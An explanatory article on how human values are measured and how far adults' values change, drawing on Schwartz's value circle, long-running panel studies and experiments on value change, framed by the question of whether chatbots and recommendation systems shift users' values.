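# How AI systems influence the formation and drift of human values

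## What values are and how a change in them is measured

Human values are abstract goals, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others, that people consider important across many situations. People form and revise them over a lifetime through reflection, the influence of other people, and the tools and media they use. AI systems now affect each of these processes, because people reason aloud with chatbots, confide in them, and read or watch what recommendation algorithms select. Whether researchers conclude that these systems change people's values depends on what they count as a value and how they measure change in it.

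Suppose a woman is offered a better job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they live, and she asks a chatbot whether to go. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) opens with much the same situation because the choice sets personal advancement against commitment to someone close. The paper later uses a version of it as an experimental task.

Her *values* might be achievement and care for the people near her. She held both before the offer arrived and will apply them to choices that have nothing to do with jobs. Her *attitude* to the other city is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, note that people can have an attitude to anything from a mosquito to capitalism, that attitudes can be negative or positive while values are mostly positive, and that attitudes matter less than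 values to a person's sense of who they are. Her *preference* is how she ranks going and staying. She may also *want* to be out of the flat tonight because the two of them have just quarrelled, and that want may be gone by morning.

A chatbot could change any one of these without changing the others. If it points out that the new employer allows three days a week of remote work, her preference may flip while her values stay the same. Or she may come to care somewhat more about advancement and still decide to stay. A researcher who records only her final choice cannot tell which of these changed. Asking for her reasons is of limited help because, as Hanel and colleagues point out, people also use values to justify attitudes they already hold.

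### The circle of values

Psychologists who study value change mostly use the theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He treats values as goals that vary in importance and guide a person's life across situations. He derives them from three problems that all people face: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with others, and ensuring the group's survival. The original theory has ten values.

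The theory is useful for studying change because of how it arranges the values. Schwartz places them in a circle, with values that a single action can serve next to each other and values that conflict further apart. For example, someone who defies an authority acts on self-direction, and probably on stimulation too, but against conformity. Openness to change (new ideas, independence) is opposite conservation (order, tradition, self-restraint), and self-enhancement (success, power) is opposite self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The table condenses the one that *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives for the ten values and their later subdivision into nineteen.

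| Higher-order group | Focus | Original ten values | Nineteen narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Personal | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Self-direction of thought; self-direction of action; stimulation; hedonism (on the border with self-enhancement) |
| Self-enhancement | Personal | Achievement, power | Achievement; power over people; power through resources; face, or public image (on the border with conservation) |
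| Conservation | Social | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security; societal security; conformity to rules; conformity to other people's feelings; tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
| Self-transcendence | Social | Benevolence, universalism | Caring; dependability; concern for equality and justice; protection of nature; tolerance |

The circle of values is a continuum, like the circle of colours, so dividing it into nineteen values is somewhat arbitrary. But Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) argue in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that finer divisions explain more. In one of their examples, from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to believe that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing one's own safety did not predict this belief at all. A single "security" score would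 have hidden this difference.

The original study, of 6,059 people in ten countries, supported the finer division into 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, then tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. But *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the validation work in China as inconsistent.

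The division into personal and social focus is easy to misread. Personal focus takes in curiosity and independence as well as ambition, so it is a good deal wider than selfishness. Social focus covers obedience to rules and respect for tradition along with kindness. Someone who moves "towards personal focus" may care less about her partner, or may just care less about what the neighbours think. (The sorting is not perfectly clean, either. Concern for one's own safety belongs to conservation, a social group, yet Schwartz and colleagues place it on the personal side of the circle.)

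### From ratings to priorities

The usual instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and each item describes a person in one sentence. In this family of questionnaires, an item for hedonism might read "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents rate how much the person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The method is deliberately indirect, because people who have never put their own values into words can still recognise someone similar. Most respondents finish in four to eight minutes.

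The scores rely on self-reports, and Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, lists the standard worries that people may be unable to judge what they value and may give the answer they expect the questioner to like. The nineteen scores also vary in reliability, which is how closely the items for one value agree, with 1 as the maximum. By the figures in Schwartz's comparison of his instruments, reliability averages 0.72 and ranges from 0.48 to 0.84. Scores for the broad groups of values are steadier because they average over more items, which is one reason to study change at that level.

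Repeated measurement is also difficult because people remember their answers. To deal with this, Rahman and colleagues split the 57 portraits into three sets of 19 and used one in each round. They had first checked on a separate group of 100 people that each short set gave nearly the same group scores as all 57 (correlations of 0.88 to 0.97).

Raw ratings still don't measure priorities. If one person marks every portrait 5 and another marks every portrait 3, neither has indicated which values matter more to them. Schwartz therefore recommends centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their scores. Suppose the woman with the job offer rates self-enhancement and conservation 4, and openness and self-transcendence 5. Some weeks later, she changes only her self-enhancement rating, raising it to 5.

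| Group | Rating before | Centred | Rating after | Centred | Change in centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 4 | −0.50 | 5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Conservation | 4 | −0.50 | 4 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Openness to change | 5 | +0.50 | 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | +0.50 | 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Her own mean | 4.50 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 | |

(In the real questionnaire the mean runs over all the items, and the groups have different numbers of them, so the fractions come out a little differently.)

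Her centred self-transcendence score fell by 0.25, although she cares about her partner exactly as much as she did before. The fall is real in the sense that self-transcendence now has less relative weight, which is the right quantity for decisions that trade one thing against another. But on its own it can't support a claim such as "chatbots make people less caring". A second person whose self-enhancement rating rose by 0.75 while her other three ratings each dropped by 0.25 would show the same centred changes. Only the raw ratings distinguish the two cases, and Borg and Bardi show that a person's mean rating can be meaningful in itself, so a careful study reports both raw and centred ratings.

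The circle offers a partial check. Hanel and colleagues cite experiments in which a change in one value moved neighbouring values in the same direction and opposite values in the other direction, but left those at right angles unchanged. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, found the same tendency for compatible and conflicting values in four studies that followed people over time. So a genuine turn towards self-enhancement should lower self-transcendence, which lies opposite, more than it lowers openness or conservation. Arithmetic alone would lower all three equally, as in the table.

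### Kinds of change

Three people rate the importance of security 3, 4 and 5, and a year later each rates it one point higher. The *mean level* has risen from 4 to 5, but each person's *standing among the others* is the same. If the ratings had instead become 5, 4 and 3, the change would not show in the average, which would still be 4, but the person who cared least about security would now care most. The order of her own values may also have changed. If she rated achievement 4 both times, it was above security at first and is now below it, which is a change in *rank order within a person*.

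Research on value change uses the term "rank order" in two ways. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of 25 experiments, uses it for the order of values within one person. In studies that follow large samples, such as the one by Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) of 3,962 people over three years, "rank-order stability" normally means that people keep their places relative to one another. This second kind of stability can be high even when a whole population's values shift in the same direction. A few widely used AI assistants could in principle cause such a shift, and a correlation between earlier and later scores would not show it.

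Scale points mean little to anyone who has not worked with the scale, so researchers report the size of a change as an *effect size*, usually Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. By Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group.

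Rahman and colleagues subtract social focus from personal focus, weighting each group of values by its number of items. In the job example, the woman in the table moves from 0.07 to 0.50 on that measure, a gain of 0.43 points. (Centring doesn't affect the gain, because it subtracts the same number from both sides.) The study's published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.84 points before anyone talked to an AI. If everyone in a sample changed as she did, by a full point on one group of values and not at all on the other three, the effect size (d) would be about 0.5. The same change in points gives a larger d in a sample of people who resemble one another, so the standard deviation is worth checking in every study.

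The remaining distinction is duration, which matters most for research on AI. A person's *value hierarchy* is a lasting order that usually changes over years, if it changes much at all. Hanel and colleagues report that in most countries people on average rank benevolence highest and power lowest. *Value priorities* are the weights that values carry in a particular judgement, and they depend heavily on what has just come to mind. For example, a film can make pleasure salient to someone who usually gives it little weight. Russo and colleagues explain that a cue activates a value through a link in memory, so a person who fills in a questionnaire at that moment rates the value higher than she otherwise would. In their account, a lasting change also requires the person to build a new way of organising what she notices and does, which is more likely when the occasions for it come gradually and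 repeatedly.

A questionnaire given straight after a conversation therefore measures momentary priorities. To learn about the hierarchy, a researcher has to ask again later, in another setting, and also question a comparison group, because merely answering questions about values can shift the answers. Only two of the 25 experiments in the Russo review measured values again after weeks or months. Momentary priorities can still have lasting consequences. The woman may accept the job because of priorities that last an afternoon, and still be living in the other city long after they have faded.

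### The formation loop and drift

Reflection, other people and technology all shape what a person values, and AI can now influence all three. The woman may think her decision through with a chatbot, her friends may pass on advice that a chatbot wrote, and a recommendation algorithm may fill her evenings with videos about ambitious careers. The preferences people express also shape how AI systems behave, because companies train the systems on people's ratings of answers and on records of use. The systems may in turn shape the values behind the next round of ratings. The term *formation loop* refers to this whole process, which may favour some groups' values over others. Audits that Rahman and colleagues review find that commercial language models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and that the people who supply preference data disagree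 widely across cultures. However, those audits examine what the systems produce and do not establish that users adopt the values the systems favour.

*Value drift* is gradual change in values that nobody decided on, whether or not it leaves the person worse off. It would be drift if, over two years of asking an assistant about work, family and money, the woman came to rank achievement above benevolence without her or anyone else choosing it. The change would show up even in settings where no assistant was present, and similar people who did not use one would show no such change. If she takes the job after one conversation, that is a choice, and her values may not have changed. If she concludes after long thought that her career should come first from now on, her values have changed, but she decided on the change, so it is not drift. If a company designs its chatbot to make users more ambitious,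 the company decided on the change, and the right word is persuasion or manipulation.

The questionnaire would not detect a change in the examples people associate with a value. Hanel and colleagues describe research in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in which people gave different examples of the same value. When asked about equality, some thought of treating all one's children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism. A person could rate equality 6 every year while the examples she has in mind slowly change.

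## How far adult values change at all

A long line of work in political science and sociology holds that adults' values mostly stay the same. Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, argued from the 1970s onwards that people form their basic values under the conditions of their youth. In his account, people who grew up with war or shortage keep putting economic and physical security first even after they become comfortable, while people who grew up in safety and plenty give more weight to self-expression. A society's values therefore change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. The sociologists Karl Mannheim and Norman Ryder had earlier made the general case for this process, called *generational replacement*.

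Generational replacement alone can move a population's average a long way. Suppose five generations of equal size, from oldest to youngest, rate self-expression 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives an average of 4. When the oldest generation dies and a new one that rates it 6 reaches adulthood, the average rises to 4.8, although nobody has changed their rating.

It is hard to tell from trends in public opinion whether individual adults change their values. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. The supporters may have changed their minds, or they may have died. To find out, researchers have to run a *panel study*, in which they interview the same people in several rounds, called *waves*. Kiley and Vaisey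 (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, worked out what the answers in such a panel should look like in each case.

### Baselines and updates

They imagine a person who answers the same question every year, such as whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. Under the *active updating model*, her answer in year t is last year's answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since:

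yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ

If she befriends a working mother and moves from "disagree" to "agree", next year she starts from "agree". Under the *settled dispositions model*, she starts every year from the same personal baseline, U:

yₜ = U + νₜ

The new friend may still shift this year's answer, but the shift leaves no trace in next year's.

The names "updating" and "settled" can both mislead. Any lasting change counts as updating, even if it involves no reasoning or good information. The settled model also fits someone who has no opinion and guesses each time, because her guesses scatter around a fixed average.

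Two waves can't separate the models. A person who answers 3 and then 5 may have changed her mind, or she may have a baseline of 4 and have strayed from it in both directions. Her third answer helps. If she updated, the best guess for it is her second answer. If she is settled, the best guess is the average of the first two, because each is an equally good sign of her baseline. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation, which they fit to a whole sample:

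E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here E(y₃) is the expected third answer, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict it. β is near 0 if people answer at random and near 1 if they are consistent. φ is the share of the predictive weight on the second answer, with the rest on the first, and α is a constant that is the same for everyone. For the person who answered 3 and then 5, with α = 0 and β = 1, the predicted third answer is 5 if φ = 1, because all the weight is on the second answer. If φ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. So a φ near 1 means that changes last, and a φ near 0.5 means that people vary around a fixed baseline.

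Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three panels of adults, each three times over four years. For each item, they tested whether estimating φ freely fit the answers enough better than fixing it at 0.5 to justify the extra parameter. For 75 items, about 40%, it did not, so those items showed no updating. Most of the 183 estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. At φ = 0.6, the prediction for the person above would be 4.2, barely different from the prediction with a fixed baseline.

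For one of the items that did show updating, the survey asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 switched answers between the first wave and the second. If all 257 had fixed baselines, about half (129) would have repeated their second answer at the third wave, because either of their first two answers could have been the stray one. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18, under 1% of the sample, as the number who changed lastingly. That is probably too low, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their answer by chance. But 37 people are still only 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey's estimates are below 1% for most items and above 5% for none, so lasting change would be rare even if the true figures were twice as high.

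Among the exceptions, all six items about gay rights showed updating, in years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana also rose in that period, but individuals showed little lasting change on the issue, so generational replacement probably accounts for most of the rise. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all because the president changed between waves and people were now judging someone else. Changes in behaviour also tended to last when they had some outside support, as when a person who starts going to church makes friends there who then expect to see her.

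### A second test and its limits

Vaisey and Kiley's (2021) follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used more of the information in the same answers. The equation above predicts only the third answer, while the new method fits a model to the averages, spreads and correlations of all three waves. If changes accumulate, answers two years apart should resemble each other more than answers four years apart, but if people have fixed baselines, the length of the gap should make no difference.

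They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel, and compared the best of four updating models with the best of two settled models. A settled model did better in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Among items that the survey asked in all three panels, a settled model did better every time for 69, and an updating model did better every time for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. (One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses the result for the 69.) Having a gun at home is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, and any sound test of lasting change should detect that.

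One reply from defenders of adult change is that most of the items concern attitudes and behaviour, such as views on public spending or confidence in banks, and that few come close to an abstract goal like security or achievement. This may not help their case much, since psychologists generally expect values to be steadier than attitudes. But one of the items closest to a value, whether children should obey or think for themselves, was among those that showed some lasting change.

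The panels also cover only four years, which is long enough to detect a conversion but hardly long enough to detect drift. And both methods detect whether anyone in the sample changes permanently, but not how many people do, as Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge. A few people who change a great deal can make an item look like a case of updating, and a small sample can hide slow change in a few others.

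Measurement error pushes φ down towards 0.5. Suppose a woman changed her mind before the second wave but ticked the wrong box that day. Her first answer then carries some information that her second lacks. Kiley and Vaisey concede that such errors hide some updating. However, when they combined several related items into one scale to reduce error, people's answers became more consistent but the estimates of φ did not rise.

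For research on AI, the most important gap in the first method is that it would miss a shift that a widely used assistant caused in a whole population. If everyone's answer rises by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ stays the same. A simple correlation has the same limitation, but the second method can allow for such shifts. Vaisey and Kiley also tried a model in which neither individuals nor averages changed, and it fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably, so large common shifts were unusual in those four years.

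### Longer panels

Change that is too slow to detect over four years might be visible over twenty. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures, including attitudes and values. He modelled each person with their own starting level and rate of change, so people could move in different directions or stay the same. He found strong support for lasting change in adults, but it was small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

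*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) compares Lersch's counts with the earlier ones. Lersch's model of personal slopes did best on 297 of the 428 measures, the settled model on 112, and the updating model on none. On average, people moved about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that pace, a shift of half a standard deviation, a medium effect by Cohen's convention, would take about seventy years.

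Lersch appears to disagree with Kiley and Vaisey mostly because they asked different questions. A study that follows enough people for enough years will detect some change in adults on most items. Edelmann and colleagues instead asked how much adults change. They divided the variation in answers to each item into stable differences between people, steady change within people, and a remainder of passing moods and errors. They then excluded the remainder and calculated what share of the rest was change. For instance, if stable differences account for 60% of all variation and change for 6%, the share is 6 ÷ 66, or about 9%.

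That example is close to what they found. Across 609 items from seven panels, the median share of systematic variation that came from change within people was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. The measure also separates items that earlier tests grouped together. Confidence in the press and confidence in religious leaders both count as updating in Kiley and Vaisey's analysis, but change within people accounts for about 16% of the systematic variation in the first and 5% in the second. The method can miss temporary influences because it assumes that each person's views change in a straight line over time. If someone changes her view for five years and then returns to her old one, the method counts that change as part of the remainder.

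### Values themselves, over twelve years

All this concerns attitudes more than values. Most studies of values and age compare people of different ages at one moment. The journalist Setionago (2026) describes a recent one in *How your personal values change as you age*. Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 80,814 adults and found that older people put more weight on conservation and younger people on openness and self-enhancement. But this kind of comparison can't show whether people come to value conservation more as they age or whether those born earlier always did. It can also hide finer differences. Within conformity, older people valued respect more but proper behaviour less, and the two trends partly cancelled out.

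Surveys taken in different years can show different patterns of values by age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, an analysis of two long German panels, describes earlier work by Cheung and Lucas on German survey data. In the surveys from the early 1990s, family values peaked in importance at around age 30 and had declined by around 60. In the 2004 and 2008 surveys, they peaked at the same age but then stayed level. Someone who saw only the earlier surveys might have concluded that family values generally become less important to people after about 30.

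Few studies have followed the same adults for long enough to show how far their values change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier projects that covered the whole adult lifespan, one German and one Dutch. The Dutch project, reported in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), surveyed the values of 1,599 people seven times from 2008 to 2020. Participants were 16 to 84 years old at the start. Leijen and colleagues used an older questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach to score nine of Schwartz's ten values, and centred the scores.

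They measured how stable each person's ranking of values was from 2008 to 2020, and how stable people's rankings relative to one another were on each value. On both measures, 1 would mean that the order didn't change and 0 that the earlier and later orders were unrelated.

| Generation | Born | People | Average age in 2008 | Match within a person, 2008 and 2020 | Places among others, 2008 and 2020 |
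|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 1925–1945 | 285 | 68 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 865 | 54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 343 | 37 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 106 | 21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | | 1,599 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

People's values probably changed less between 2008 and 2020 than the correlation of 0.44 suggests, because answers from consecutive waves, one to three years apart, already correlated at only 0.53. If the whole gap between 0.53 and 1 came from lasting changes in values, with each new answer starting from the last, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.02 after six such steps (0.53 to the sixth power). If people had fixed baselines and the gap came from passing noise, it would have stayed at 0.53. The observed 0.44 is much closer to the fixed-baseline result. If noise was about equally strong in every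 wave, a rough calculation puts the correlation between people's underlying values in 2008 and in 2020 at about 0.8. Their values did change over the twelve years, but most of the variation from one wave to the next was noise or passing moods.

The averages help separate differences between generations from the effects of age. Millennials valued pleasure and a comfortable life (hedonism) more than the oldest generation did, and no generation's rating changed reliably in twelve years. Schwartz had suggested that hedonism declines in old age because the senses grow less sharp. The Dutch figures fit Inglehart's account better, since people seem to have kept the liking for pleasure they had in youth.

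Stimulation, the wish for an exciting life, followed quite a different pattern. In Leijen and colleagues' model, Millennials started 0.98 points above the oldest generation, and the gap narrowed by 0.054 points a year, or about 0.65 points by 2020. Two-thirds of the generational difference that a single survey would have shown in 2008 therefore disappeared as the Millennials grew up. They also came to rate security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence higher and power lower. The older generations changed less, though security rose somewhat among Generation X and the baby boomers.

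The study included only 106 Millennials and measured stimulation with a single question. The 1,599 participants are the 24% of the original sample who answered every time, and they were older and slightly better educated than those who dropped out. If people whose lives are in upheaval tend to leave panels, a study of those who stay will understate change. The Netherlands is also a rich, peaceful country, where few people in those twelve years had to rethink their values because of war or hunger.

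### Age or events

Young adults' values change more than older adults' do, perhaps because the young are more impressionable, or perhaps because more happens to them. Within twelve years, a 21-year-old is likely to leave education, start work, move and perhaps have a child, while a 68-year-old has already done most of this.

Kiley and Vaisey's results give some support to each explanation. Of the 108 items that showed any updating, 22 differed clearly by age. Fourteen of these showed more lasting change among the young. For some, including trust in other people and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. The other eight showed more lasting change among older people. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about at 20. That pattern makes more sense if people revise a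 view when they have to confront the question, at whatever age.

Bardi and colleagues compared the two explanations directly in the four studies described earlier. The more life-changing events people had been through, the more their values had changed. Once these events were taken into account, age made only a marginal difference. In earlier research on people whose lives had not been upended, value scores correlated at about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years. Among 811 pupils in Bardi and colleagues' research, with an average age of 15, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.68 after only nine months. As a group, the pupils had moved towards power and achievement and away from benevolence and universalism. Adults' values also changed. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* gives the two-year correlations for the Australian adults in the fourth study as 0.26 for power and 0.58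 for self-direction. Power was also the least stable value in the Dutch panel and self-direction the most stable, so the difference between them is probably not due to chance in one sample.

However, it is hard to tell whether life events change people's values, because people partly choose those events. A woman who has begun to care more about achievement is more likely to take a job in another city, and researchers who find that her values differ after the move may attribute to it a change that came earlier. Research on personality traits, which are patterns of behaviour such as sociability and are distinct from values, also gives reason to expect only small changes. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023), a review of 44 studies, describes the effects in earlier work as small and inconsistent. Edelmann and colleagues cite an estimate that people with a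 graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shift by about 0.2 standard deviations towards moral relativism, compared with people who have no degree. That was the largest effect of education in the original study, and it followed years of immersion in a new environment.

An event can also change values temporarily. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which the importance people placed on security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its former level. They suggest that people had adapted to the danger and, once it receded, had nothing left to adapt to. The same reasoning would explain the churchgoers and gun owners in the American panels, whose changes lasted because something in their surroundings sustained them.

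### What to expect of a new influence

When an adult's circumstances are settled, the best forecast is that an effect on their values will fade. Suppose a man who usually rates achievement 3 rates it 5 just after a long talk with a chatbot about his career. Given only these numbers and a φ of 0.5, the equation predicts that his next answer will be 4. But a researcher who knows that the talk produced the 5 should guess close to 3, though only a later measurement can show whether that guess is right.

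The forecast is less reliable for lasting influences. Nearly all the evidence above comes from years before chatbots were widely used, when adults were responding to television, friends, employers, politicians and the early internet. Vaisey and Kiley warn that an attitude that looks settled in one period may change permanently if circumstances change. An assistant that a person consults every day for years is more like a change in circumstances than a single event, and the panels do not directly measure its effect.

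Values can change more in people under about 30, and in people of any age who are starting a job, becoming parents or moving to another country. Much of the formation happens before 18, the youngest age the American surveys cover. If a technology mainly affects the young, surveys of all adults will show little change at first. The average will shift over decades as people who grew up with the technology replace those who did not. By the time the shift is clear, the first generation's values may already have settled.

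## How reflection and choice change values

Panel studies can measure how much adults' values change, but they can't show how the change happens. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin (2011) proposed a model of this process that first explains why values usually stay stable. A value works like a *schema*, a mental framework that people use to interpret events. People remember what fits their schemas better than what doesn't, and they reinterpret what doesn't fit. They also rarely think deeply about their values, so they rarely have cause to doubt them.

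In the model, a change in values has to start with something in a person's surroundings, and it can follow two routes. On the *automatic route*, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved from a collectivist country to an individualist one. Her flatmate suggests a trip to a spa, in the local language. She associates that language with individualist values, so she thinks of the pleasure rather than the cost. She has no reason to resist an influence she hasn't noticed, and the next time she gets such an offer, pleasure will come to mind a little more easily.

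On the *effortful route*, something makes the person think about the value itself, and she may decide that it matters more or less than she thought. She can also resist the change, because she knows what is happening. A cue that begins on the automatic route can lead to the effortful one if it is strong or frequent enough for her to notice.

By either route, the change will probably fade, because the old schema still has more connections to the rest of her thinking. For it to last on the automatic route, the same cues have to recur until the new schema is stronger. On the effortful route, repeated challenges in the same direction remind her of what she concluded before. In the panel studies' terms, repetition moves the baseline, whereas a single cue only produces a departure from it. Bardi and Goodwin allow, however, that a single long discussion may be enough if it makes her connect the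 value to many parts of her life, because later she will remember the arguments as well as the conclusion.

### Five ways a change can start

Bardi and Goodwin list five *facilitators*, or things that start a change. Suppose the woman with the job offer accepts it and joins a sales firm in the other city.

A board beside the lift shows an employee the month's best sellers and brings achievement to mind every morning, which is called *priming*. Her new hours rule out the weekday evenings she used to spend with friends, while her manager rewards initiative. People tend to give less importance to values they can't pursue and adopt the ones their surroundings reward, which is called *adaptation*. Security is an exception because people who lack it value it more. Its importance rose after the bombings in Oklahoma City and London. The employee also begins to think of herself as one of the team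 and to see events as her colleagues do, which is called *identification*.

After a month she notices that she has worked late most nights and concludes that she must be more ambitious than she thought. Bardi and Goodwin call this *consistency maintenance*, because she is adjusting her view of her values to match her behaviour. Finally, the firm sends her to a workshop on the importance of ambition, which is *direct persuasion*. Bardi and Goodwin doubt that much value change starts this way, since people resist it. They expect it to work best when a person has no strong opinion about a value, or already holds it and can be encouraged to hold it more firmly.

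Priming works mainly by the automatic route and persuasion by the effortful one, while the other three can use both. The five processes are hard to separate outside the laboratory. For example, Bardi and Goodwin cite a study in which employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later. Either adaptation or consistency maintenance could explain that change.

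### How well the automatic route stands up

Most of the direct evidence for the automatic route comes from priming experiments. In one that Bardi and Goodwin describe, American and Chinese participants did a task that made them think in terms of either "I" or "we", and then rated their values. Those who had thought in terms of "I" gave more importance to individualist values. In another study, Chinese people who were fluent in English gave more importance to individualist values when they answered a values questionnaire in English. These studies compared different groups, so they can't show that any one person's ratings changed. A later experiment in the review by Russo and colleagues tested the same people twice. Among 179 students in China, ratings of personal-focus values rose after they saw pictures of Western culture (d = 0.40), and ratings of social-focus values rose after they saw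 pictures of Chinese culture (d = 0.43).

Since Bardi and Goodwin published their model, other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. In one of the original experiments, people who had come across words such as "succeed" and "achieve" then did better at a word puzzle. Christine Harris and colleagues tried twice to reproduce this kind of effect and reported in 2013 that they had failed both times. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, published by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues in 2009, built partly on the original result. It reported that priming security made students tidier and less curious, and that priming achievement made them better at puzzles and less helpful. One of its experiments used 116 students in three groups, or about 39 in each. Until someone repeats the 2009 experiments with larger samples, they are weak evidence that subtle cues change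 behaviour.

The effects on ratings are easier to believe because the cue is usually closer to the question. For instance, British students rated self-transcendence higher after imagining having a child, and it would be surprising if that had no influence on their next few answers. But under the model, a lasting change would require much more. Cues that people barely notice would have to add up over months to a new schema, and none of these experiments tests that. Immigrants and new parents sometimes change their values, but they also think about their new lives, talk about them and get rewarded for fitting in. So the automatic route to a lasting change is still a hypothesis, and the failed replications weaken the case for it.

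### Experiments that make people think

Russo and colleagues searched for experiments designed to change values as Schwartz defines them, and found 25, in 14 articles from 1998 to 2019. Most participants were students, and most were women. Fourteen experiments were designed to raise self-transcendence alone and six more included it among their targets, so there is much less evidence on whether an experimenter could make people more ambitious or more traditional. Where the articles reported effect sizes, these were mostly small to medium. The reported sizes are probably somewhat inflated, because the review covered only peer-reviewed work and journals tend to reject studies that show no effect.

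The only very large effect comes from a study of four volunteers who spent 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated life in space. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptation is the most effective facilitator, but a study of four people with no comparison group can't support that claim.

The oldest of the methods is *self-confrontation*, which Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University began developing in 1966. Students first rank a list of values, and the experimenter then gives an unflattering interpretation of their ranking. For example, the experimenter told students who ranked freedom high and equality low that they apparently cared more about their own freedom than other people's (Brown, 1972, *Attitude Change and Values*). Rokeach thought that many people are unaware of such inconsistencies in their values, and that students who notice this one become dissatisfied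 with themselves and move equality up the list to feel better.

Rokeach reported that students' rankings were still different more than a year later, which would make this the most durable effect of any experiment described here. But when Brown tried a version of the message about labour unions, it did no better than the control condition. According to Bardi and Goodwin, the size of the change the method produced did not depend on whether students thought the information valid or accepted the interpretation of their own values. They infer that automatic processes were also at work, but students who just wanted to look less selfish would have produced the same result.

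Maio and colleagues used a later version on 175 students at Cardiff University. Each student ranked 16 values, then saw a made-up ranking presented as the average for other Cardiff students. This ranking had a different set of four values at the top for each experimental group. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering account of people who hold the favoured values, and wrote down why their fellow students might hold them. A control group did a memory task. Everyone then ranked 16 values that had not been on the first list, so nobody could copy the supposed average.

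When the made-up ranking favoured self-transcendence, self-transcendence values ranked 2.34 places higher on average than before. Places in a ranking are limited, so the other three groups of values had to lose 2.34 places between them. An equal split would have been about 0.8 each, but self-enhancement fell by 2.60 places, and openness and conservation hardly moved. The made-up ranking had put all three at about the same level, so it can't explain why only self-enhancement fell. Schwartz's circle can, because self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. The result is good evidence that the students were responding to the meaning of the values. It doesn't show how long the change lasted, because everything happened in one session.

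### What happens when people give reasons

Self-confrontation pushes people in a chosen direction. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) examined whether people's values would change if they merely thought about why they held them. They suspected that most values are *truisms*, beliefs that nearly everyone around a person shares and few question, so someone may believe that equality matters without ever having needed a reason.

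Maio and Olson asked students to rate the importance of self-transcendence values, such as equality and helpfulness. Some students then listed reasons why they considered these values important or unimportant, while others listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. All of them then rated the values again. The ratings changed among students who had analysed their values. If these students had already had good reasons for their ratings, the ratings should have stayed much the same. In a second experiment, Maio and Olson gave some students supporting arguments beforehand, and analysing reasons then had no effect. This fits their explanation that the ratings in the first experiment changed because students had little reasoning behind them.

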